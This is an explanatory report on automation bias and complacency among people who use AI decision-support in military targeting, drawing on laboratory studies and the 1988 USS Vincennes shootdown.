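# Perceived reliability, trust and complacency in AI-assisted military targeting

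## Machine recommendations in targeting, and what overreliance means

Targeting is the military process of choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it, and checking the result. Armed forces have used software for this work for decades, and most of it applied fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. Newer systems learn patterns from large volumes of imagery, intercepted communications and location data, and some of them propose targets. An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an option, such as a target, which a person accepts or rejects. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it.

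Militaries expect the person who accepts or rejects a machine's recommendation to catch its mistakes. Whether that person does depends on how they treat a machine that is, or seems, usually right. Some people stop checking its output or discount evidence against it, while others reject correct advice. Either habit can lead to deaths, for example if someone accepts a false target or dismisses a correct warning that a building is a hospital.

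Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, sort the software by what it produces. Descriptive software might display every vehicle that stopped at a building last month. Predictive software might estimate which of the drivers belong to an armed group. Prescriptive software recommends a course of action, including which weapon to use. One product can do all three. They also caution that the word "support" assumes the software helps the human decision-maker, which it may not do.

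### From nomination to assessment

The US targeting procedure shows where a mistake can enter and where someone can still catch it. *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine manual since replaced by a newer edition, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment. Staff can run several phases at once and return to earlier ones.

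Suppose someone nominates a warehouse at the edge of a town as a rocket store. Analysts fill an electronic folder with intelligence on the building's function, location and value to the enemy. If the commander sees a high risk that the description is wrong, or that civilians also use the building, intelligence agencies can vet the target by examining what the building really is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because the agencies lack the capacity. If the agencies express doubt, their answer does not bind the commander. A board or similar body then validates the target by assessing whether a strike would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also maintain a no-strike list of legally protected places. The manual's examples include schools, which is relevant to the February 2026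 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

These checks depend heavily on the folder. A lawyer who reads that the warehouse stores rockets will probably find it a lawful target, and a search of the no-strike list will not find it if nobody has entered it there. Evidence that the warehouse now holds flour can help only if it reaches the folder or the people reading it. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, quotes another Pentagon manual on the strategic damage that careless target development can do in extreme cases.

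Once the warehouse is on the validated list, a component of the force nominates it for a particular period of operations. The commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list of nominated targets. Specialists match a weapon to the building and estimate the harm to civilians and property, though commanders may not decide on that estimate alone. The specialists also start from the folder's description of what the building is. Before the commander decides, intelligence agencies should be able to raise their concerns again, especially if much time has passed since validation.

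During the mission, planners and crews check the target again, confirming its identity and position and asking whether hitting it still serves the operation. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, including any to people and objects other than the target, and recommend whether to attack again. Contradicting information (evidence available to the user or the organisation that the machine's output is wrong) then comes too late to protect the people in the building, but it can prevent a second strike and be used to correct the target folder.

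When a target appears during current operations, usually within a 24-hour cycle, staff go through the same steps in less time and may know less about the target when they strike.

AI can be used at nearly every step of targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues list the detection, validation, nomination and prioritisation of targets, as well as the choice of weapon. The Pentagon has reportedly used AI in Iran to generate hundreds of target recommendations, locate and rank the targets, and evaluate their legality, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. One of the systems used is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported targeting software, built by Palantir. An interviewee told CBS News that algorithms also assign strike assets and assess damage. Members of the US House have drafted a requirement for Pentagon guidelines on such systems. The draft covers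 everything from operational planning to "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

Using software at several steps can make the checks less independent than they look. Suppose one model labels a warehouse a rocket store, another ranks it by that label, and a third uses the same folder to classify the strike as lawful. The commander sees three results that agree, but all three depend on one guess. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that having a person somewhere in this chain does not guarantee careful judgement, because many people and several systems interact before anyone decides.

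### Trust, reliance and error

Suppose the analyst who handles the warehouse has a program that flags buildings as rocket stores. In trials, about 90 of every 100 flags were correct, but after a long run of good results the analyst thinks the figure is 98. (All figures for this program are invented.) The 98 is the program's perceived reliability, which is how often users believe a system is right and can differ from how often it is right. In 1,000 flags, the analyst would expect 20 mistakes, but there would be about 100.

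Trust is an attitude, the analyst's willingness to count on the program, while reliance is what the analyst does with its flags. Analysts who trust the program more usually rely on it more, but an analyst who distrusts it may still pass its flags on when time is short, and one who trusts it may still look at other evidence.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Checking a more reliable system somewhat less can be sensible, so the term applies only when operators check too little. Drawing on psychological research, Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, explains that operators can slip into a false sense of security after a system has been accurate for a long time. A heavy workload also encourages complacency, as does having little left to do oneself.

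Overreliance can cancel the gain from a more accurate program. If 10 of a program's 100 flags are wrong and the analyst catches half of the errors, five wrong targets go forward. If an improved version makes only six errors but the analyst has stopped checking, all six go forward.

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, so that the user follows its errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong machine recommendation, as when the analyst nominates the warehouse even though its folder contains last week's drone video of workers loading sacks of flour. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Suppose the program also marks protected sites but has not marked the clinic behind the warehouse. The analyst sees no mark and looks no further, although the clinic's sign is visible in the video. Coco observes that automation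 bias would hardly matter if the machine were always right. Because the bias does harm only when the machine is wrong, a unit can have it for months before an error exposes it.

After learning of the flour depot error, the analyst may start to distrust the program too much, dismissing a real rocket store it flags or assuming that a correctly marked school is another glitch. Algorithm aversion is rejecting machine advice that is correct, or better than the alternative. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) note that people do this after seeing a system err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. They add that all but one of the studies of overtrust they discuss leave out this opposite tendency.

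Rejecting a machine's advice is not a mistake when the advice is wrong. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a warning of incoming US missiles to be a false alarm and did not respond with force. Coco cites him as an example of caution. But a single outcome is weak evidence of an officer's disposition, because one who distrusted every alarm would have made the same call.

Trust should instead be calibrated, so that reliance on a system matches how well it performs in the current conditions. Suppose the program is right 95% of the time over open desert, where four-fifths of its flags arise, and 70% of the time in towns, where its images are old. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, but that figure is too low for the desert and too high for towns. A calibrated analyst would keep checking the desert flags, since one in twenty is wrong and an error could kill people, but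 would spend far more effort on each flag in a town.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Two analysts can make the same commission error for different reasons. One nominates the warehouse without opening the drone video. The other watches the video, notices the flour, and nominates the building anyway because the program has been right all month. Writing in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*, Jovchevski and colleagues call the first error weak automation bias, in which users do not consult available evidence against the machine's recommendation. They call the second strong automation bias, in which users know of such evidence and follow the machine regardless. "Weak" refers to how little the user engages with the evidence, not to the damage from the strike, which is the same in both cases.

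The distinction reflects two explanations of why people over-rely on machines. Some psychologists hold that people save mental effort by using the machine's cue instead of searching for information themselves. Others hold that people trust the machine too much, believing that it knows better than they do. Saving effort explains well why an analyst would leave the video unopened, a weak form of overreliance that is close to complacency, but it poorly explains overreliance in an analyst who has already watched the video and done the work.

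The two analysts need different remedies. The one who never looked at the video has to be brought to open it. More time helps, and accountability may too. In one experiment, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their accuracy. Telling the other analyst to look harder achieves little, because that analyst needs a reason to trust this particular flag less. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest "defeaters", signals in the system that expose a possible flaw, either by casting doubt on the data (the image is 14 months old) or by contesting the conclusion (here is the flour). They also suggest software that questions users about a recommendation before they act on it. They expect such tools to help against weak bias as well, but concede that users may come to treat them as a formality.

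The strong form may not always be a bias. If the program beats analysts on average, an unsure analyst who defers to it seems to be reasoning well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that calibration depends on how the system actually performs, regardless of the user's confidence. More persuasively, they give the example of a loan officer who defers to a scoring system despite knowing that its data underrepresent applicants like the one being assessed. An analyst who knows that the program's town images are old is in the same position. Where the user knows of no such weakness, deferring may be reasonable, and it takes a record of many decisions to show whether it improves results. In a pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experts gave up their own estimate for the machine's 67 times; 29 of those switches improved the result and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong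 one.

Either form of bias requires that the contrary evidence was within the user's reach. Jovchevski and colleagues propose testing whether a person with the expertise for the role could have recognised it with optimal effort. A video in a database fails this test if the analyst cannot open it or has no reasonable time to watch it. In such cases the fault does not lie in the analyst's trust, even if the organisation held the contradicting information.

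### When the organisation orders acceptance

Suppose a commander knows from trial results that one flag in ten is wrong, and tells analysts to spend 20 seconds on each flag and pass on everything the program scores above a set threshold. The analyst again passes on the warehouse, but nobody has necessarily overestimated the program. The analyst may distrust it and still obey, and the commander is right about its reliability. One can still dispute the policy of accepting a known error rate in exchange for speed or volume when each error can kill civilians.

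Lavender, an Israeli system, produced lists of potential targets in Gaza. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that, to the extent that operators had no reasonable time to verify a target or act on what they found, the resulting deaths are cases of wrongful use or misuse rather than automation bias. They see a similar pattern in civilian life. In a Canadian survey, many judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably, but preferred to use them because the tools reduced the professional risk of a decision.

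Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly, tracing automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, whose training and procedures can build it in. Their example of the British Post Office shows how belief in a system can combine with management decisions. The organisation's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 branch operators, despite substantial evidence that the software was at fault. Orders also shape habits, and an analyst who passes on flags for months under a 20-second rule may stop doubting them.

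The narrower usage is still better for working out what went wrong in a particular strike. To show operator bias, an investigator needs to know what the operator believed, what evidence was available, and how much time there was to consult it. Evidence of a command policy comes from orders, quotas, time limits and score thresholds. If such a policy caused the error, retraining the operator will do little while the policy remains in place.

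Organisations also shape reliance before a system reaches its users, when they test and buy it. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its technical specification while engineers are still building it, for instance by measuring how many rocket stores it finds in a set of labelled images. Operational testing tries the system with its intended users under realistic conditions, so it can show whether tired analysts with a queue of flags still open the video. Acquisition is the wider process of setting a military requirement, then funding, buying and fielding a system to meet it. In the United States that process is under pressure to move faster. The Brennan Center reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called the acquisition of new weapons technology "unacceptably slow" and has ordered many changes.

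## Laboratory experiments on reliability and checking

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure how people supervise reliable machines, mostly using flight simulators on desktop computers. Most participants were students, and none were choosing targets. But unlike the investigator of a real strike, an experimenter can give the same task to people with a less reliable machine, or with none, and count what each group notices.

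### Why people check a steady machine less

The invented program from the previous section flags buildings as rocket stores and is right 90% of the time. If an analyst opens the drone video for every flag, each check takes several minutes, and nine times out of ten it only confirms the flag. Meanwhile the analyst has other work, perhaps a report due within the hour, and feels the consequences of neglecting it at once. Skipping a video usually has no visible consequences, so the analyst's attention moves to the other work, even without a decision to trust the program.

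Checking less also makes the program look better than it is. Suppose 10 out of 100 flags are wrong. An analyst who catches eight of them will estimate the program's accuracy at about 92%, while one who catches three will estimate it at 97% and have a reason to check even less. Outside information could correct this estimate, but in targeting it may come late or never, for instance if nobody visits the site of a strike.

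The pattern of errors may matter as well as their number. Each period of poor performance reminds users that a program can fail, and they get no such reminder if its performance is constant.

### The 1993 experiments and what followed

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, directly tested the effect of steady reliability. Across two experiments, 40 people did four 30-minute sessions of a simulated flight. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. Reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions the routine detected. It stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

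After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. Both groups had the same work to do, so workload alone cannot explain the gap. But the gap appeared only when participants also had to steer and manage fuel. When watching the systems was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

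May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but even then they did worse than people who monitored by hand.

Real equipment fails less often than the systems in most experiments. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies closer to real conditions, in which participants flew manually while monitoring several aircraft displays. The studies also tested whether participants would detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and performance declined further as participants gained experience with the system, which consisted largely of watching it work correctly. Monitoring was also worse on the more mentally demanding displays.

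Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, apparently covers the same two studies. It adds that participants who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored less well overall.

Later researchers have questioned whether competing tasks are necessary. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, note that most research links automation bias to multitasking, but that it has also appeared among people with only one task. One suggested reason is that the machine's output is difficult to verify. This is compatible with the 1993 result if people check less when checking takes more effort. A participant in a simulator can check by glancing at a gauge, which takes almost no effort when there is nothing else to do. An analyst who has to find a video, watch it and interpret it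 needs more time and effort, even with no other work. Removing an analyst's other duties may therefore help less than the 1993 experiments suggest.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

In the 1993 experiments, the automation could fail only by giving no signal. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, used an aid that could also recommend the wrong action, so participants could make both omission and commission errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details.

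Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters warned participants that the aid could make mistakes and told them that the gauges and map were always right, so the correct response was to follow the gauge or map whenever it disagreed with the aid.

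Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a cause for alarm about cockpit design, but the aided students still did better overall. They averaged 88.67 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.68 for the unaided students. On the 88 events where the aid worked properly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. The aided students therefore gained about 11 correct responses where the aid was right, and lost about two where it was silent and about four where it was wrong.

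Average performance can improve while the most serious errors become more common, because every event has equal weight in the average. By that measure the aid was worth having, but in targeting, 11 more correctly identified vehicles would not make up for a strike on an occupied house.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but their average estimates were about 81% and 82%. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. High perceived reliability can encourage overreliance, but overreliance can evidently occur without it.

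Skitka also asked students about their attitudes. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The correlation was 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Believing that monitoring the gauges is the aid's job may be more dangerous than believing that the aid is accurate. The results on perceived reliability are harder to interpret. According to the table of correlations, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but Skitka's text describes the opposite relationship. Students also gave their estimates afterwards, so those who had caught the aid's mistakes would naturally have rated it lower.

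A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the second member shared responsibility for monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling students that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. The students in each pair shared one set of displays, so their result is discouraging for military procedures in which several people look at the same flag, but less so for those in which the second reviewer has different information.

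Students in a simulator have little at stake and little expertise, so professionals may behave differently. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate. The experts had a time limit for half of the images in each round. The AI improved performance overall, but the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts depended less on the AI.

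The 7% is not comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that the students followed, because it is probably a share of all judgements, including those in which the AI was right. The experiment is probably the one behind the 38 harmful switches mentioned in the previous section, and 38 is about 7% of the 560 judgements that 28 experts would make on 20 images. A 2017 meta-analysis that Rosbach and colleagues cite is a closer comparison, and it found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. The basic finding of the 1990s therefore extends to trained professionals and newer software, though the size of the effect varies a great deal with the task.

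### Looking without taking in

Researchers at first studied complacency and automation bias separately, complacency mainly as poor monitoring and automation bias mainly as poor decisions. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that both are largely problems of attention.

In one model, a person's attitudes and the machine's record together create a tendency to check too little, which is stronger when the machine is consistent and highly reliable. Whether this tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation, especially on how many other tasks need attention. If it does, the person gives less attention to the raw information and more to the machine's output. The tendency grows with each uneventful hour and weakens when the person notices a failure.

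People can fail to attend to information even while looking at it. Parasuraman and Manzey drew on experiments in which participants had to call up each reading to see it, so the software recorded which readings they had viewed. Some participants called up every reading needed to show that the machine's diagnosis was wrong, but followed it anyway. They may have understood the readings but trusted the machine more, or they may have looked at the readings without taking them in.

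The previous section described one analyst who never opened the drone video and another who saw the flour and nominated the warehouse regardless. The attention model adds a third, who plays the video to the end but cannot say afterwards what the workers were carrying. This analyst does not fit neatly into weak or strong automation bias. A log would record that the analyst had the video open for 90 seconds, and a supervisor might take that as proof of a proper check. Asking the analyst what the video showed would be a better test, but people also forget things they took in, so it cannot always separate inattention from misplaced trust.

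Evidence from real flights also points towards attention. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, recounts an analysis of 143 aviation incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. The most frequent reason pilots failed to monitor was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less frequent category. The incidents are old, and Gawron's review cites nothing published after 2001. The findings also depend on what pilots chose to report, and pilots may find distraction easier to notice or admit than excessive trust.

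Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire on their potential for complacency, then monitored an automated system while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Students with high scores did worse at monitoring, but they also did worse at tracking, which involved no automation. Their scores also correlated strongly (0.71) with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs. The questionnaire may therefore largely measure absent-mindedness. If so, it would be a mistake to use it to screen out analysts who trust machines too much.

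### When less checking is reasonable

The psychologist Neville Moray objected to much of this research. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, argue that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for failing to detect signals. Someone with a dozen things to watch cannot watch them all at once. How often they should check each one depends on how likely it is to go wrong, how quickly it could do so, how serious a miss would be, and what else they must neglect while checking it.

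An operator who checks instruments at the optimal rate will still miss some faults. For example, if the best schedule allows a glance at a gauge every ten seconds and a fault shows for only four, the operator will miss 60% of such faults. Moray therefore held that a missed fault does not by itself prove complacency. A researcher must work out the optimal rate of checking and show that the operator checked less often than that. Moray called checking more often than the optimal rate "scepticism".

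The objection is a reasonable one against the 1993 experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues counted how many failures people detected, not how often they looked. Participants with variable reliability also had good reason to look more often, because the routine might have just become less reliable. Still, detection was lower under constant reliability whether that reliability was high or low, and saving effort is a weak reason to neglect a routine that often fails.

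Moray's objection applies less well to the results of Skitka and colleagues. The unaided students had the same gauges and joystick task, and they caught 97% of the events that the aid failed to announce, so it was possible to catch them within the workload. The aided students' tracking was not significantly better, so they had no clear gain in steering that might have justified looking away from the gauges. Following the aid's wrong instructions is even harder to excuse, because each instruction identified the gauge or map point to look at, and a glance there would have revealed the error.

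The students risked nothing by being wrong, so checking rarely may have been reasonable for them, even if it was not reasonable for the task as the experimenters described it. The same defence does not apply to a targeting analyst. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program is 98% accurate and that a thorough check takes five minutes and always exposes a false flag. Finding one would take 50 checks on average, or a little over four hours. That may be too long for an online shop deciding which parcels to inspect. But when a false flag can kill a family, four hours of checking is justified, and an analyst who has that time but stops checking because the program is nearly always right is complacent by Moray's standard.

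### Why a better system can let more errors through

As the previous section showed, an improved program can let more errors through if people stop checking it. Rare errors are also harder to catch for people who keep checking. Someone who rarely finds an error comes to expect none, searches faster, gives up sooner and has less practice at recognising one. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect in visual search. People searching bags for weapons miss a larger share of them when weapons are rare. An analyst who handles 50 flags a day sees about five false ones a day if the program is 90% reliable, but only about one every four days if it is 99.5% reliable.

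Whether the better program lets fewer errors through depends on which falls faster, the number of errors or the share caught. The number that pass is

Errors passed = N(1 − r)(1 − d)

where N is the number of recommendations, r is the system's reliability, and d is the share of its errors that users catch. The first bracket is the share of recommendations that are wrong and the second is the share of those that users miss. The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any real system.

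| Reliability (r) | Share of errors caught (d) | Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Caught | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 50 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.98 | 0.30 | 20 | 6 | 14 |

Moving from 90% to 95% reliability halves the number of wrong recommendations, but 35 get through instead of 20 because users catch so few of them. At 98% the system is good enough to make up for the weaker checking. The break-even point is where the more reliable system, with d = 0.30, also lets 20 errors pass:

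1,000 × (1 − r) × 0.70 = 20

so 1 − r = 20/700, or about 0.029, and r is about 0.971. If checking falls this far, a system has to be more than about 97.1% reliable before it improves on the 90% system with careful users. One can also hold reliability at 95% and ask how much checking has to survive. The answer is 60%, since users would have to catch 30 of the 50 errors to let no more than 20 through.

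How far checking falls has to be measured. The students in the simulator caught about 35% of the aid's wrong instructions, close to the 0.30 in the example, but their task was too different from analysts' work to give an estimate for them. The fall from 0.80 to 0.30 is also large for such a small rise in reliability. If checking fell only to 0.70, the 95% system would let 15 errors pass and would be the better choice.

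In the formula, all errors are equally harmful and equally easy to catch. If engineers fix a program's obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be the hardest to see, and d will fall even if users are as careful as before. The formula also leaves out threats that the system never flags and correct recommendations that users reject. Suppose the careful users of the 90% system wrongly reject 5% of its correct flags, while the less careful users of the 98% system reject only 1%. The first group loses 45 correct flags and the second about 10. Anyone choosing between two systems would need to know how many errors users accept and how many correct flags they reject, and to judge how much worse it is to strike the wrong building than to miss the right one.

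### Trust, use and checking

Even if trust makes people check less, several experiments suggest that asking users how much they trust a system would be a poor way to judge how much they check it, partly because people do not always use a machine more when it is better.

In a 1996 experiment by Victor Riley that Gawron recounts, students kept a marker on target while classifying characters as letters or numbers, a task they could hand over to an automated system. The system was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% of participants used it under normal conditions, and 50% when the workload was high. Some of this restraint was sensible, because at 50% accuracy the system was no better than guessing. But the proportion using it did not fall after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation throughout the period in which it was failing.

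Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding and Operator*, found a clearer case of underuse in a simulated military surveillance task. Participants with a more reliable system trusted it more, but they did not hand the task over to it more often. They tended to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable or when keeping control meant running out of time.

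A US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study found a similar gap among Army aviators. In Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, 17 active-duty aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, carried out four simulated tasks at once: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for each task themselves, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. Each aviator did four trials of about five minutes, two with automation that was 70% reliable and two with automation that was 90% reliable.

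The aviators used the automation for about the same share of the time at both levels. Neither their general inclination to trust technology, measured beforehand, nor their trust in this system, measured after each trial, predicted how much they used it. Circumstances mattered more, including workload, since they accepted prompts more often when it was high. Of 68 trials, they switched on the automation for resource management in 59 and for tracking in 51, but for communications in only 25 and for system monitoring in 24. Their scores rose by about one point for every additional 10% of the time that the automation was on. They did not report a lower workload, however, and Ranes and colleagues suggest that this was because the aviators kept watching the automation.

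This does not show that reliability has no effect on complacency, because the experiment measured how long the automation was on, not whether the aviators checked it or caught its errors. An aviator who watched it closely would count the same as one who looked away. The four trials together lasted about 20 minutes, which is roughly how long the effect took to appear in the 1993 experiments. Reliability also varied between trials, which is closer to the condition that kept people alert in 1993. With only 17 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect of either reliability or trust.

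The aviators' results are therefore compatible with those of Bailey and Scerbo, who found that monitoring got worse as trust rose. Trust may have little influence on whether a busy person turns a machine on, but more on how closely they then watch it. Neither a trust questionnaire nor a record of use will show whether analysts still catch a system's errors, so an armed force that wants to know has to give them errors and count how many they miss.

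## Two air-defence failures: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Armed forces automated air defence decades before they used AI to find targets on the ground, because a crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire at something flying towards it. A computer turns radar returns into tracks, each representing one object in the air, and helps the crew work out which tracks are hostile. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner while the ship's computer correctly recorded that it was climbing. In 2003 American crews operating the Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft after their computers wrongly reported incoming missiles. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the crews, much like targeting analysts, had to decide how far to trust a computer's information about a target.

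### The last seven minutes of Iran Air 655

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis recorded its data and many of the crew's button presses on tape. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could therefore compare the recorded data with what the crew remembered. Testimony from a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, supported the tapes.

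On the morning of 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus with 290 people aboard, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. It left 27 minutes late and headed straight towards the ship.

Naval crews query an approaching aircraft with a radio signal, and its transponder answers with a code. This is called identification friend or foe (IFF). Any aircraft can answer in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The airliner answered only in Mode III, with the code 6760.

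| Time (UTC) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis (feet) | Events aboard the Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 | 900 | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0650 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 0651 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
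| 0652 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain holds fire, and the crew repeats its radio warnings |
| 0653 | 16 | 11,230 | Shortly after this, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 0654:05 | about 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 0654:43 | 8 | 13,500 | The first missile hits |

The report of an F-14 came from a genuine Mode II reading, probably of a different aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track at take-off and interrogated it through a separate IFF unit. That unit covered one area at a time, and the operator had to move the area by hand to follow the selected track. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals unusually far that day, so the unit could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis computer never attached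 the Mode II code to the airliner.

The tactical information coordinator, who kept the senior officers informed about aircraft, questioned the airliner again after hearing the report. He got only a Mode III answer but still became convinced that the aircraft was an F-14. A colleague labelled it an F-14 on the large screen in front of the captain.

The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The same coordinator then began calling out falling altitudes, and was shouting towards the end, while his own console showed a steady climb. Three others agreed with him that the aircraft was descending, though they may not have reached that view independently. Crew members had been reading the computer's altitudes aloud in radio warnings to the aircraft, and in about three minutes those had risen from 4,000 feet to 10,000.

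Investigators could not fully explain the mistake. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and listeners may have taken it for altitude. Or he may have read the wrong number on his screen. Naval medical advisers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously fit new information to an event they expect. The crew had reason to expect an attack, since Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Several men later remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet, a height it passed 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

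Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes another possible cause. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then changed it to 4131, the number under which the Sides had reported the same aircraft. Soon afterwards 4474 belonged to an American aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, so anyone who called up the old number would have seen that aircraft's data. The tapes show that one operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds, when the American aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, but the airliner was flying at about 380. The similar speeds suggest a mix-up of tracks, but the US Department of Defense found that none had occurred, and one brief look by one operator would not explain all the reports of a descent.

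### What the crew could have learned from Aegis

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and as climbing. Aegis did show that it was climbing, but did not identify it as civilian. In endorsing the investigation, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not even tell how large an aircraft was. A Mode III code was weak evidence that an aircraft was civilian, because a fighter could send one too. The airliner's speed did not rule out a fighter either, since Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots. The airliner was inside a civil air corridor, but such corridors took up more than half of the Gulf and an attacker could use one as cover.

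The Aegis data therefore contained two useful facts, the aircraft's climb and the lack of a Mode II code, but neither proved that it was an airliner. The investigators concluded only that the captain "might not have engaged" if he had relied solely on the computer's information.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. The chairman thought it unlikely to have decided whether the captain fired, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The sequence of events gives Crist's view some support. The captain held fire at 20 miles, when he had already heard that the aircraft was an F-14. By the time he fired, he had also heard that it was diving at him, but it was also much closer, and the evidence does not show how much each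 factor influenced him.

The large screen could not display altitude, and the captain was mostly watching the gunboats. He relied on an experienced officer beside him to follow the air threat. That officer's console showed the correct altitude, but he did not look at it. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with these people and found them reliable.

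Even a glance would have given him only one altitude reading. Aegis had no indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so he would have had to compare that reading with an earlier one to see a climb. Ding recounts that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued heatedly for such an indicator in the 1970s and lost. Navy tests had also been easier than combat. According to a congressional audit published three weeks after the shootdown, crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when and from where the next threat would come.

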